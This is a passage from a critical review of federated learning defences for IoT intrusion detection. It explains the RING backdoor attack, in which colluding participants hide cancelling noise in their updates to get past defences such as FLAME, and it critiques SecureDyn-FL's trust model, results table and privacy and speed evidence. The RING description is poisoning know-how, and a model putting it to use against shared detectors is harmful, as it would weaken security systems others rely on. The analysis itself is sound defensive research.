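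Their attack, RING, gets both advantages with the same trick as secure aggregation. If two malicious participants want to add the change $b$, one sends $b + r$ and the other $b - r$, where $r$ looks like ordinary privacy noise. Each update seems harmless on its own, but the noise cancels in the sum and leaves $2b$. RING's real noise is more elaborate but relies on this cancellation. Across three image datasets and one text dataset, the backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average against six defences, including FLAME. All the countermeasures Li and colleagues tried reduced either accuracy or privacy.

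This is a serious problem for any plan to combine FLAME with noise from the participants. FLAME's own noise does not cause the problem, because the server adds it after checking the updates. Nobody appears to have tried RING on a traffic detector, but the cancellation works for any list of parameters. The attacker needs at least two participants, which is easy for a botnet but harder in a small group of companies that know each other.

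### SecureDyn-FL's claim to do both

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflict for IoT intrusion detection. Participants encrypt their updates, and a separate central auditor checks them for poisoning before the server adds them up. The auditor groups similar updates, measures how far each one lies from its group, and tracks how that distance changes between rounds. It then accepts each update, gives it less weight or rejects it. Tracking participants over time is a sensible addition, since FLAME judges each round on its own.

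The server sees only encrypted updates, but what the auditor sees is much less clear. In the protocol, the auditor generates every participant's public and private keys, so it could decrypt everything. In their later security argument, however, Soomro and colleagues assume that no single party knows the keys. The auditor must also calculate distances between updates, but the encryption scheme described in detail supports only addition. They state that the auditor learns nothing about the updates, but they do not explain how it could calculate the distances without reading them. They also name two different encryption schemes in different parts of the paper.

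The simplest reading is that the auditor can read the updates and everyone has to trust it. The design would then protect participants from the server by giving the server's former access to another organisation. That may be worthwhile if participants trust a regulator, for example, more than the company that runs the server. But FLAME's two-server version checks updates without letting any single party read them, which this design does not achieve.

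The poisoning tests mainly used N-BaIoT, with 20 participants. The table gives results for a setting in which half the participants had only benign traffic and the other half had only attack traffic. The last column shows the best result among four competing defences, which did not include FLAME.

| Poisoning attack | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, SecureDyn-FL | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, SecureDyn-FL | Attack success, best competing defence |
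|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.4% | – | – | – |
| Benign traffic labelled as attacks | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Attacks labelled as benign | 92.6% | 98.1% | 13.7% | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Both kinds of false label | 83.9% | 96.9% | 15.6% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Enlarged updates | 46.4% | 98.2% | 50.9% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Identical poisoned updates | 46.0% | 99.0% | 52.7% | 4.1% | 1.0% |

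The best evidence for SecureDyn-FL is that it did reasonably well against all five attacks, while each competing defence failed badly against at least one. But a different competitor beat it on each of the last three attacks, although the text says SecureDyn-FL had the lowest attack success against identical poisoned updates. A malware author would most want to label attacks as benign, and SecureDyn-FL let the most through in that case. The headline accuracy of 99.0% is also odd, because it was measured under attack and is higher than the 98.4% measured without one.

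Soomro and colleagues left the attackers most likely to defeat the system out of their tests: participants who cooperate with each other, a server that cooperates with a participant, and attackers who adapt to the defence. Yet the abstract says that the auditor detects adaptive attacks. RING needs cooperating participants, and the FLAME paper tests several adaptive attacks.

The privacy test has a different weakness. When the researchers ran gradient inversion on unencrypted updates, the similarity between real and reconstructed records was 0.78, where 1 means identical. Encryption reduced this to 0.07 and lowered the accuracy of membership inference from 82% to 51%, about the same as guessing. These results show that, as expected, an attacker without the key can't read encrypted data. The researchers did not attack the sum of the updates, the global model or the auditor's view, where any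 remaining leak would be.

Even the result for ordinary updates is hard to interpret. The similarity measure was designed for images and compares neighbouring pixels, which have no equivalent in a traffic record. Participants with 1,000 records, training for four epochs in batches of 64, would take 64 local steps before sending an update. Attacks on images usually recover little after that many steps. Soomro and colleagues do not say whether they attacked such an update or a single gradient.

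Some of the speed claims also have weak support. The graphs that show SecureDyn-FL learning faster than four earlier detectors use curves labeled synthetic in the captions, drawn from the final accuracies that those detectors' developers had reported. The encryption may be slow for small devices. With a 2,048-bit key, encrypting one number took 0.098 seconds on a laptop processor. The detector's network has at least 40,960 weights before pruning, so encrypting them one at a time at that speed would take more than an hour per round.
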